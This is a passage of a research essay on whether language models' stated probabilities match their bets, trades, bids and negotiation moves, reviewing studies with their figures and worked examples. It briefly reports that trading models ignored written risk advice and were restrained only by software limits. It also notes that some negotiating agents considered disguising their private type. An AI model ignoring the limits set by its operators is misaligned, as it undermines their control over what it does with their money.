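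Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotone. Six more, including all four for diabetes, were compatible with choices that sometimes did not shift, and only Llama's choices on fever clearly shifted the wrong way. Monotonicity can hold even where sufficiency fails badly. On infant crying, Llama had the largest failure of sufficiency in the study and also the clearest monotonicity. Its decisions shifted in the right direction with its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of what the decisions revealed.

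Recalibrating the probabilities to match observed frequencies did not fix the failure of sufficiency, and often made it larger. The recalibration method keeps the stated probabilities in order and sometimes merges neighbouring ones, so it can discard information but not add any.

The researchers also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, which should make no difference to an honest answer. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 with high reasoning typically moved by 0.07, less than they varied between repetitions of the same question, while Llama's moved by 0.22, over twice their usual variation. A model's success in these tests did not predict whether its probabilities were coherent with one another. No model was consistently the most coherent, and most were considerably less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities.

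The variation between repetitions suggests that some failures may come from noise in the stated probabilities rather than from the lack of a definite belief. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.20 for some patients and 0.60 for others, both accurate, but it sometimes states 0.40 for either group. If it diagnoses illness only in the 0.60 group, then among patients with a stated probability of 0.40, those it diagnoses as ill will be ill three times as often as the rest. The record fails sufficiency even though the model based every decision on a definite belief. In the experiment, answers to the same question typically varied by about 0.10, so we would expect noise alone to cause some failures.

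One remedy is to average several answers. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) elicits each probability five times, in sessions that don't mention actions or payoffs, and uses the mean as the model's belief. Another remedy is to stop treating any single response as the belief.

### Belief as a hidden variable

Smolin and Wilder take this second approach. They represent a model's degree of belief in each case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which influences every response but can't be read exactly from any one of them. If the model has a belief in their sense, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of its responses and predict the others.

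The method assumes that z comes from some distribution across cases and that, once z is fixed, the responses are independent of one another. Any tendency for the responses to agree must therefore come through z. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of yes is given by

logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where the logit of a number is the logarithm of its odds, ln[z/(1 − z)]. The parameter β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and the model is equally likely to choose either option when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. The stated probability follows a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its average is z, and a larger φ means less scatter. With z = 0.30 and φ = 20, for example, stated probabilities typically fall within about 0.10 of 0.30.

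A higher z can only make a yes more likely, and the observer fits the same α and β to all the cases in a subject. Without these restrictions, a complicated enough rule could reproduce any behaviour from a single real number.

Suppose, for example, that the degree of belief in rain, z, is 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, each equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the odds that the trading model buys a rain contract equal the square of the ratio between the odds of z and the odds implied by the price (the case β = 2). The model buys at $0.20 and declines at $0.33. A belief of 0.10 makes the purchase unlikely and a belief of 0.50 makes the refusal unlikely, so the probabilities of the three values become 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24. The observer can predict a new decision, such as whether the model buys at $0.10, by averaging the chance of buying over the three values, weighted by these probabilities, which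 gives about 84%.

### Sixteen responses to each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two versions of a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

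For each case they collected 16 responses. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice among five ranges and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One had no instructions about risk. The remaining 12 came from four probability thresholds, each presented in three ways. For the 20% threshold, for instance:

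- The instruction was to act if the probability was at least 20%.
- Wrongly failing to act was four times as costly as wrongly acting.
- A bet won four points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise.

An agent that maximises expected points should make the same choice in all three.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and, in those cases, predicted the decisions from the reports and the reports from the decisions. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For highly capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the responses. Weaker models scored much lower. One hidden number seems to have been enough, since adding a second or allowing more flexible relationships between z and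 the responses made almost no difference.

A sceptic could object that the method had seen examples of every question during fitting, and so might have learned only how answers to familiar questions go together. Smolin and Wilder therefore held out one of the three presentations, or a whole subject, or both at once. To make this possible they used the threshold stated in the prompt, τ, in a common rule for all the decisions:

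logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

The strongest models remained highly predictable even in the hardest version, where the rule had to predict a kind of decision it had not been fitted to. For example, a rule fitted to decisions about kidney patients and Werewolf players had to predict decisions about experiments. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models. Predictions for Werewolf also became worse when z was estimated only from the reports of likelihood.

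For the best models, a single numerical probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from 15 other responses, measured as concordance above chance. An observer with a capable model can therefore get most of the benefit of the full method by asking one question instead of 15. With a weak model, the number summarises the belief less well, and the belief is less closely connected to what the model does.

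Smolin and Wilder also measured how much information about the true outcome remained in a decision after accounting for the estimated z. For highly capable models, the average violation of sufficiency was below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. This supports the idea that noise in single answers caused some of the failures in the medical study, although the models, tasks and measures differ. The test is also rather easy to pass, because the estimate of z used all 16 responses, including the decision being tested.

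None of this shows that z is a state inside the network. In the kidney task, a single number would predict quite well the behaviour of a model that responded only to the patient's age in every prompt. An interpretationist could say that such a model has a crude belief about kidney disease, while a realist would want to know whether the network represents the disease at all. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful description for prediction, and they leave tasks with more than one decision to future work.

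### When the presentation changes the choice

A model may state that an event has a 60% chance and still decline a bet that would win two points for every point at risk. These responses appear to conflict, since the bet is worth taking at any probability above a third. But if the model reliably accepts such bets only when its stated probability exceeds 65%, its bets still depend on its degree of belief, even though it doesn't maximise expected points.

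Researchers can look for this in the fitted thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction in another form. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose fitted thresholds were close to those in the prompts. Smolin and Wilder do not call the differences irrational, since an agent that dislikes risk could be more cautious about bets. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities, so the models convert a belief into an answer on a different scale for each kind of question.

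Instructions with explicit thresholds also help detect uniform distortion. The method uses the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of z, so if a model always states half its degree of belief, z will also be half its degree of belief. But with a prompt to act at 20%, this model should start to act when z reaches 0.10, because its degree of belief is then 20%. Close agreement between fitted and instructed thresholds is therefore evidence that the stated probabilities are on the right scale, provided the model is trying to follow the instruction.

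*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* likewise builds all its decisions from one threshold, but uses more varied stories. At a threshold of 0.20, insurance might cost 100 and pay 500, while a bet of 100 might bring a net gain of 400. Matching the numbers lets a researcher attribute a change in the model's choice to the story instead of the stakes.

### One belief per model or one per run?

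Current models often reason in writing before they answer, and chance affects what they write. In a game of Werewolf, a model might treat a player's silence as a sign of guilt in one run and as ordinary caution in another. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to examine whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to a single run of it.

They took 30 cases in each subject and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a number. They then asked for a probability five separate times from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each subject. Answers to the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, and differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variation between answers to the same case.

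In a further experiment, they had the model reason through each case 20 times and collected all 16 responses after each run. They could then predict a response from other responses in the same run or from responses in a different run. Predictions from a different run were still fairly good, so runs of the same model tend to share much of their belief. Predictions from the same run were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin.

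This gives some support to Goldstein and Lederman's rule of roughly one agent per conversation, although the runs are clearly related. The result also complicates tests that pool trades from different sessions, because a model that reasons before it trades may form different beliefs from identical evidence. Two purchases that fit no single belief might come from two runs that each acted sensibly on their own conclusions. An experimenter can reduce this risk by generating the reasoning once and continuing from that same text for every trade.

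### Estimating what mistakes cost the model

If a stated probability is a reasonable measure of a model's belief, an observer can use it to infer the model's preferences from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the same four medical tasks and models. They assigned a penalty to each false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill), false negative (missing an illness) and refusal to decide. They then found the penalties that made the model's decisions most probable, assuming that it chooses options with a lower expected penalty more often. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful, because multiplying all of them and the noise in the model's choices by the same number leaves the probabilities of its decisions unchanged.

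Ignoring the noise, suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a refusal. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 4p for declaring the patient healthy and 0.5 for refusing. The model should declare the patient healthy when p is below 0.125, diagnose illness when p is above 0.5 and refuse in between. An observer who sees these two switching points can work back to the losses.

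These estimates depend on the model's stated probability matching its degree of belief. If its degree of belief were always half the number it states, the real switching points would be 0.0625 and 0.25, and the losses would be 0.75 for a refusal and 12 for a false negative. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors made little difference. Noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical loss ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers changed the ratios by less than 2%. These checks do not cover a distortion in one direction, which could change the estimates a great deal.

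With the fitted costs, an agent that minimised expected cost would have made the same decision as the model in 61–82% of cases, depending on the model. With the costs that the models themselves reported, the match was only 24–60%. The models typically exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Their probabilities were therefore better evidence about their decisions than their accounts of their own priorities. The fitted costs may have matched well partly because some models refused to decide in nearly every case, which can be predicted from a low enough cost of refusing with little use of the probabilities.

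Instructions to adopt particular costs usually moved the fitted costs in the right direction, but some models changed too little, some changed too much, and in a minority of settings the costs moved the wrong way. The researchers predicted how much each instruction would improve a model's decisions if the model fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs the model seemed to have adopted, but they had estimated those costs from the same decisions they used to measure the improvements.

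Supplying a probability changed the models' fitted costs, which was less expected. When the prompt included a model's own earlier estimate, 85–100% of its decisions matched its fitted costs, but the models acted as if refusing to decide now had a higher cost. The same happened when the prompt gave the true probability. Predictions that replaced the model's belief with the true probability but left its costs unchanged correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 when the costs could change too.

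This is a difficulty for any method that states a probability in the prompt to hold the model's belief fixed, such as Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's use of hypothetical probabilities. If stating the probability also changes how the model weighs the outcomes, the inferred values may not apply to decisions it makes without a stated probability.

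## Do language models bet and trade on the probabilities they state?

In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single degree of belief explained most of what the strongest models said and decided. Those models did not see a market price, which gives a trader evidence of what other people think. In one study that included a price, models often bet against their own stated probabilities, but in another their trades followed their forecasts. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the model could read when it traded.

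### Betting against a stated probability

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that seven language models gave for 366 open questions with the models' bets on the same questions. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

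Each model's probability was measured in two ways. The first was the number the model gave when asked for its probability. The second came from having the model answer T or F, and was the probability of the token T divided by the total for both tokens. For the bet, the model was given an imaginary $100 and shown the crowd's probability as a market price. It had to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility function.

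For any degree of belief, each utility function has a best bet. With linear utility, the model should stake all $100 on the side it believes is underpriced. With logarithmic utility, it should stake the fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of its money on Yes when its degree of belief q is above the price p. This fraction comes from solving the earlier stake formula for the stake. At a price of 0.454, a model that puts the probability at 0.554 should bet $18.30 on Yes, and one that puts it at 0.354 should bet about $22 on No.

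Pal and colleagues then measured how many dollars each bet was from the model's own best bet. With logarithmic utility, most models were further from their best bets than if they had never bet at all. Because a model might only be bad at choosing amounts, the researchers also checked which side it bet on, ignoring the amount. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and some of the stronger ones, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not. The bets were still far from random, since their directions under the two utility functions agreed about 85–90% of the time, a figure that Pal and colleagues call a correlation.

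To test whether the models understood the betting task, the researchers offered them bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75 for heads. The numbers below are distances in dollars from the best bet, where 0 is perfect and 200 means staking everything on the wrong side.

| Model | Linear utility, price 0.25 | Linear utility, price 0.75 | Logarithmic utility, price 0.25 | Logarithmic utility, price 0.75 |
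|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 50 | 24 | 94 |

In the coin test, every model except Gemma chose the right side each time, so poor arithmetic can't explain why GPT-4o bet against its own forecasts. But the test leaves out part of the problem, because a market price contains no information about whether a fair coin will land heads, while a crowd's forecast of a company's revenue may contain a great deal.

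### Did the price change the belief?

The bet prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes the price and an instruction to the model to form its own estimate before betting, but not the probability the model stated earlier. A model could therefore form a new belief after seeing the price and bet correctly on it, and the bet would still count as inconsistent if the new belief fell on the other side of the price from the stated probability. Some revision would be reasonable, since at least 100 people had forecast each question, but how much depends on how efficient the model believes the market is. The researchers write that they told the models the market was fair, but the printed prompt describes it as inefficient.

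Moving part of the way towards the price does not reverse a bet, however. Suppose a model states 0.70 and then sees a price of 0.45. If it moves halfway, to 0.575, it should still bet on Yes, though its best bet under logarithmic utility falls from $45 to $23. Deference to the market can therefore explain a small bet, but it can explain a bet on the wrong side only if the model adopts the price completely. In that case no bet has an expected profit, but the prompt required one, so the model's choice of side would be arbitrary and the rate of matching bets could fall to about half.

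Something must push the bets in a particular direction to produce a rate well below half. One candidate is the printed prompt's only worked example, in which a trader bets on Yes when their probability is ten points above the market's. A model that imitated this example would bet on Yes almost every time, which would be wrong whenever its own probability was below the price. If both utility prompts contained such an example, the bets made under the two prompts would also agree. The 85–90% agreement could therefore come from a habit of betting on Yes rather than a second, stable belief.

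Token-based probabilities cause a separate problem. A model that believes an event is 70% likely, but can answer only T or F, may choose T almost every time, which gives a token-based probability of 0.97. If the price is 0.80, the model should bet on No, but the test counts a bet on Yes as correct. This doesn't explain the mismatches found when models stated their probabilities as numbers.

An experimenter could learn more by offering the same question at many prices and telling the model that they were drawn at random, so the prices would carry no information about the event. If the model bet on Yes at every price up to 0.45 and on No at every higher one, its bets would imply a probability of about 0.45, even if it had stated a different one. If it bet on Yes at both 0.05 and 0.95, its bets would reflect a habit of choosing Yes rather than a probability.

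Other results in the same paper make it harder to conclude that the models lacked usable beliefs. Pal and colleagues had the models answer questions about code, facts, science and mathematics, then challenged the answers. A model that acts on its confidence should more often defend the answers it is more confident in. The researchers measured this by the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, the best of the seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44. Confidence therefore seems to have influenced the GPT models' behaviour in conversation, even though they had often bet the wrong way.

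The models were also bad at revising their probabilities. In a test with medical records, they used some of a patient's measurements to estimate the chance of diabetes, then estimated it again after seeing the rest. Pal and colleagues compared the second estimate with the one Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. These probabilities were token-based and so have the weakness described above, but the results suggest that a market price could also move a model's estimate in ways it would not move a sensible forecaster's.

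### When the forecast comes just before the trade

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found a much closer connection between forecasts and trades. They ran simulated stock markets with fourteen language models. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 24 traders split between two models. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5% and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. Since the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout.

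In every period, each model wrote an analysis of the market, forecast the share price over four horizons and then placed its orders. A forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned a bonus. Ouyang and Sui used about 64,000 observations to estimate how a trader's forecasts were related to whether it tried to buy more shares than it sold in the following period. They allowed for lasting differences between traders, rounds and simulations. Treating the forecasts as expected returns, as they do, their coefficients have the following meaning:

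| Forecast horizon | Coefficient | Change in the chance of net buying if the expected return is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Current period | 0.504 | 5.0 percentage points |
| Two periods ahead | 0.340 | 3.4 percentage points |
| Five periods ahead | 0.286 | 2.9 percentage points |
| Ten periods ahead | 0.220 | 2.2 percentage points |

All four coefficients are clearly above zero. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the models traded on their beliefs much more closely than human investors do, citing a 2021 study by Giglio and colleagues in which people's portfolios responded only weakly to their expectations. I don't think the coefficients support this comparison, because they concern whether a trader was a net buyer, while the human study concerned how people divided their portfolios. Five percentage points is also a modest response, because a trader who cared only about expected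 money would switch to buying as soon as the expected return passed the 5% on cash, though traders who had already spent their cash could not.

Past trades also affected selling in a way that the forecasts did not explain. With the same average forecast, a trader was about three percentage points more likely to be a net seller if the price was above the average price it had paid for its shares. Ouyang and Sui treat this as the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell winning investments too early. Some of this selling could be sensible, because when a share price rises, shares make up more of the trader's wealth, and a cautious trader may sell a few to restore the balance.

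Ouyang and Sui offer a simple explanation for the link between forecasts and trades. Once a model has written that the price will rise to 18, that forecast is part of the input from which it generates its orders, and so acts as a prompt to buy. Relating forecasts to the following period's trades does not remove this effect, because the models wrote a new forecast before each set of orders and also carried written plans from one period to the next.

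This weakens the trades as independent evidence of belief. A model with no settled opinion about the share might write 18 more or less at random, then buy because buying fits that number. The forecast and the trade would agree, although the model had no belief before the forecast. An interpretationist could reply that the model acquired the belief by writing it down, much as a person may form an opinion while filling in a questionnaire. That seems a fair description of a model that always writes a forecast before it trades, but it gives little reason to expect the same belief when the model trades without writing one.

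### Keeping forecasts and trades apart

Pal and colleagues suggest that models would act more consistently if they stated their beliefs before acting. Ouyang and Sui's explanation implies that this should work, and it could help someone who wants a predictable trading program. But if a researcher uses it to measure a belief the model already has, the agreement between statement and action will be partly a product of the method.

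Asking for the forecast and the trade in separate sessions keeps one answer from influencing the other, but the model may reason its way to a different belief in each session, as happened in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. The sessions may also contain different information, as when only the bet prompt shows a market price. To solve both problems, the experimenter can have the model reason once, with the price in view and without naming a probability. The experimenter can then ask for a probability in one copy of the conversation and a trade in another, so that neither answer influences the other.

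The experimenter could also measure the influence of the written forecast by changing it. If a model writes 15, the experimenter could replace it with 18 and let the model continue to its orders. If the model then buys as much as one that wrote 18 itself, its orders depend on the written number. If its orders stay the same, something else in the reasoning or the network guides them.

Smolin and Wilder's results show that capable models' answers can still agree when they are separated. Smolin and Wilder mostly tested newer models than Pal and colleagues did, and used tasks with no market price, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered more.

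### Orders from a fixed rule

In some experiments, the model never chooses a trade. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten language-model agents answered questions with two possible answers and stated their confidence, and a program then placed the bets. If an agent's confidence c was above the price p of its chosen answer, the program spent a fraction c − p of the agent's wealth on that answer, up to 95%. Otherwise it placed no bet.

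Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.90, the price is 0.60, and the program spends the difference, 30% of the agent's wealth. An observer who knows this rule can add 0.30 to 0.60 and recover the stated confidence, but this adds no evidence about belief because the confidence was already on record. An observer who does not know the rule and assumes logarithmic utility will wrongly infer a probability of 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.72. Even perfect agreement between confidence and trades would not be evidence about belief here, because the program guarantees it.

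Begin and colleagues were instead studying whether agents built from the same model make the same mistakes. The rule does little harm for that purpose, because their result concerns the agents' answers and would hold even if the program had placed no bets. The correlation between two honest agents' errors was about 0.70. By their formula, ten such agents are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. They found that fine-tuning on human or automated preferences between answers was a major cause of the correlation.

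Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, studied the trading rule itself. They took forecasts and prices from an earlier run of their own agent on Polymarket, a prediction market, and applied five rules to the same record:

| Rule | Return on money staked |
|---|---|
| Bet $10 on every forecast that promises a profit | −10.7% |
| Bet on the same forecasts, with more money where the forecast differs more from the price | −55.5% |
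| Bet $10 only where the difference exceeds five percentage points | −9.3% |
| Bet $10 after further checks on confidence, liquidity and risk | −4.7% |
| Apply the same checks, then choose the stake by a cautious formula | +15.9% |

The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329 on the questions with known outcomes, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. One trading rule still made a profit. Each rule made only 42 to 58 trades, so the ranking of the rules is uncertain, but their results differed enough to show that an agent's profits are a poor guide to its beliefs.

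The cautious formula would also mislead an observer who tried to infer the forecast from the stake. Because the forecast may be wrong, the formula sets the stake at a quarter of the amount that would maximize expected logarithmic utility. With a forecast of 0.60 and a price of 0.40, the stake is a twelfth of the available money instead of a third. An observer who assumed the stake maximized expected logarithmic utility would infer a probability of 0.45. A model that had read about such a rule in training and applied it without being told to would appear just as unsure of its forecast.

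### Losses, fees and refusals to trade

Several groups have let language models choose their own trades in prediction markets. Wang and colleagues report that in Prediction Arena, six leading models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events. All six lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. The models often ignored written advice about risk, and only limits built into the software restrained them. Wang and colleagues also describe PolyBench, a test on live market data in which most models lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they stated their probabilities confidently.

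These losses do not show that the models traded against their forecasts. A model that follows bad forecasts will lose money, and one with fairly good forecasts can still lose money to fees. On Kalshi, an order that trades immediately at $0.50 costs an extra 1.75 cents per contract in fees (Arora and Malpani, 2026, *PredictionMarketBench*), so a model that correctly puts the probability at 0.51 should not place it.

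Arora and Malpani replayed four past events from the exchange and let GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, trade in them. It traded 2,077 contracts and lost 2.8% of its money. A program that traded at random lost only 0.1%, largely because it traded just 83 contracts. The model's instructions were to compare prices with its own probability estimates and trade only when it saw a clear advantage. Arora and Malpani do not report those estimates. Without the estimate behind each order, an observer can't tell whether the model had false beliefs, ignored its beliefs or misjudged the fees.

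A model may also have good reasons to pass up a trade that its forecast favours. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs $0.50 when the trader puts the probability at 0.60. The expected profit is 20%, but if the event is five years away, a bond paying 4% a year would earn about 22% over the same period. The trader should therefore pay at most 0.60/1.22, or $0.49, for the contract. By the same reasoning, it should bet against the event only if the price is above $0.67. Between those prices it should not trade, even though it assigns the event an exact probability.

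Maresca simulated markets of language-model traders and varied how long they had to wait for the outcome while keeping their information the same. The traders put about 75% of their wealth into the market when the wait was four days and 17% when it was two years. With a two-year wait and interest paid on their holdings, they put in 62%. The longer wait moved prices by less than one percentage point, so an observer would have been wrong to read the small stakes as doubt about the event.

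### Inferring a belief from how far a trader moves the price

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, used a market in which a trade can reveal a probability without any question about it. An automated market maker buys and sells at a price that rises with each purchase and falls with each sale. It uses the logarithmic payments that Paleka and colleagues used for their arbitrageur. If a trader moves the price from p to p′, its expected profit is proportional to

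q ln(p′/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

The derivative with respect to p′ is q/p′ − (1 − q)/(1 − p′), which is zero when p′ = q. A trader that maximises its expected profit from the current trade should therefore buy or sell until the price equals its degree of belief. The new price is then an implied probability. This inference can fail if the trader plans to trade again, because it may hold back to profit from its information later. Galanis told some traders to consider only the current round and others to plan ahead, but the instruction had no detectable effect on market accuracy.

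He gave three language-model traders private clues and had them trade in turn. Because he chose the odds of every clue, he could calculate what each trader ought to believe. In one version, the contract paid out if all three clues were Yes, and each clue had an even chance of being Yes. A first trader that saw a Yes should have moved the price to 0.25. A second trader with a Yes should have inferred the first trader's clue from that price and raised it to 0.50, and a third with a Yes should have raised it to 1. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the models did not have to calculate that themselves.

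The final prices were accurate in the simple versions but not in the complicated ones. Across the first 1,772 markets, the median price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.50 in the hardest, where each trader saw two of the three clues. In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions and failed about as often in the hardest. When they failed in the hardest version, the price ended near 0.5 more often than it had with the earlier models, and close to the wrong answer less often.

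Galanis describes these prices as hedging. The traders may have failed to work out what the others knew and so thought the two answers equally likely, or they may have favoured one answer but been reluctant to push the price towards it. Galanis asked the models for a trade and a private justification, but not for a probability. If he had also asked for a probability in a separate copy of each conversation, he could have distinguished a trader that stated 0.90 but left the price at 0.5 from one that stated 0.5.

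## What do bids, offers and agreements reveal in a negotiation?

A negotiator can often gain by pretending to want a contract less than it does, whereas a trader who buys at a posted price cannot. Suppose a language model is buying a second-hand coffee machine for the café. The machine is worth $1,250 if it works and nothing otherwise, and the model's degree of belief that it works is 0.80. The most the model should pay, called its reservation price, is therefore $1,000. If it opened by offering $1,000, the seller would have no reason to take less, so it might offer $600 instead. An observer who mistook that offer for the model's reservation price would infer a degree of belief of 0.48. For similar reasons, the seller asks for more than it would accept.

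### Working back from a bid to a value

In some auctions, economists can recover the values that bidders conceal. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. A bidder that bids its full value makes no profit even if it wins, whereas a lower bid is less likely to win but yields a profit if it does.

Suppose there are two bidders who care only about expected money, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the other's is. If the rival always bids half its value, a bid of b wins when the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b for any b up to 0.5. A bidder with value v therefore expects to gain

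2b(v − b).

The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. So an agent's best reply to a rival that bids half its value is to do the same. If both bid this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.60.

An observer of real auctions seldom knows how values are distributed. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the bids themselves and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution, without assuming that it has any particular shape. Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, g(b) the density of bids near b, and n the number of bidders. A bid of b beats all the others with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the bidder maximises (v − b)G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative to zero gives

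v = b + G(b)/[(n − 1)g(b)].

*Structural Models of Auctions* describes the difference between a bidder's value and their bid as a markup, which is large where bids are sparse and shrinks as the number of bidders grows. The observer can estimate the markup from past bids and add it to each bid to calculate the bidder's value. For example, suppose that in a series of two-bidder auctions 40% of bids are at or below $30, and about 2% fall within each one-dollar range near $30. The markup is 0.40/0.02 = $20, so a bid of $30 implies a value of $50.

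The method needs a bidder that responds in the best way to the bids its rivals really make. With values between 0 and 1, the same bid of 0.30 can come from very different bidders:

| How the bidder chooses | Value behind a bid of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium against one rival | 0.60 |
| Equilibrium against one rival, when both value a gain at its square root | 0.45 |
| Wrongly believes that it faces four rivals | 0.375 |
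| Always bids its full value | 0.30 |

A language model that learned in training to state prices frankly might belong in the last row, and the formula would then estimate its value at twice the true figure. Economists with field data have the same difficulty with the second row. According to *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, theory predicts few direct signs of risk aversion in bids, and those few are hard to test. Researchers usually assume instead that the bids come from an equilibrium.

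An experimenter can assign a learned agent's value and infer its beliefs from its bid, instead of inferring the value. A model that knows its value is 0.60 and bids 0.45 is bidding three quarters of its value, the equilibrium bid against three rivals. If it has only one rival, it may be overestimating the competition or be risk-averse.

The formula also assumes that learning one another's values would not change bidders' own. This is more plausible for a painting bought to hang at home than for a rain contract. A rival who bids little for the contract may have seen a drier forecast, and the winner tends to be whoever saw the wettest one. A careful bidder therefore bases its bid on the probability of rain given that everyone else bid less, which is lower than its degree of belief before the auction.

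### Bounds from offers and refusals

Bargaining is harder to undo because an offer depends on how many rounds remain, how patient each side is and what each thinks the other will accept. If both sides would rather walk away than trade at a loss, an observer can still infer limits from single moves:

| Move | Buyer's reservation price | Seller's reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a binding offer of $600, or accepts $600 | at least $600 | at most $600 |
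| Refuses $600 when no further offer is possible | at most $600 | at least $600 |
| Refuses $600 with more rounds to come | not settled | not settled |

An early refusal is weak evidence of a negotiator's reservation price, because the negotiator may expect a better offer later. Suppose the buyer of the coffee machine refuses $700 because it thinks there is a 90% chance of getting the machine for $600 in the next round and a 10% chance of losing it. If the buyer's reservation price is v, accepting is worth v − 700 and waiting is worth 0.9(v − 600), so waiting is better for any v below $1,600. The refusal therefore shows only that the buyer's reservation price is below $1,600, not that it is below $700.

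An agreement also gives only one bound on each side's limit. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. If they settle at $230,000, an observer who does not know these limits learns that the seller's is at most $230,000 and the buyer's is at least $230,000.

Opening offers can distinguish negotiators who hold different private information. In a supply-chain experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gave some language-model buyers private information that called for large orders ("high-type" buyers) and gave others information that called for small ones ("low-type" buyers). When buyers moved first, the high types opened by asking for 77.8 units on average and the low types for 41.6. Opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.91. The openings were informative because buyers rarely disguised their type.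 In theory, a high-type buyer can gain by passing for a low-type one, but the reasoning of high-type buyers showed signs of this in only about 14% of their turns. Openings would reveal less if buyers did this more often.

The speed of concessions is also revealing. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the best sellers opened far above their cost and lowered their prices in measured steps, so different buyers paid different prices. Buyers that conceded quickly and evenly revealed at once what they were willing to pay.

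### Experiments with known reservation prices

Researchers can check such inferences by setting the limits themselves. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Depending on the condition, both, only one or neither knew the other's limit. A profitable deal was always possible, and the models reached one in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition.

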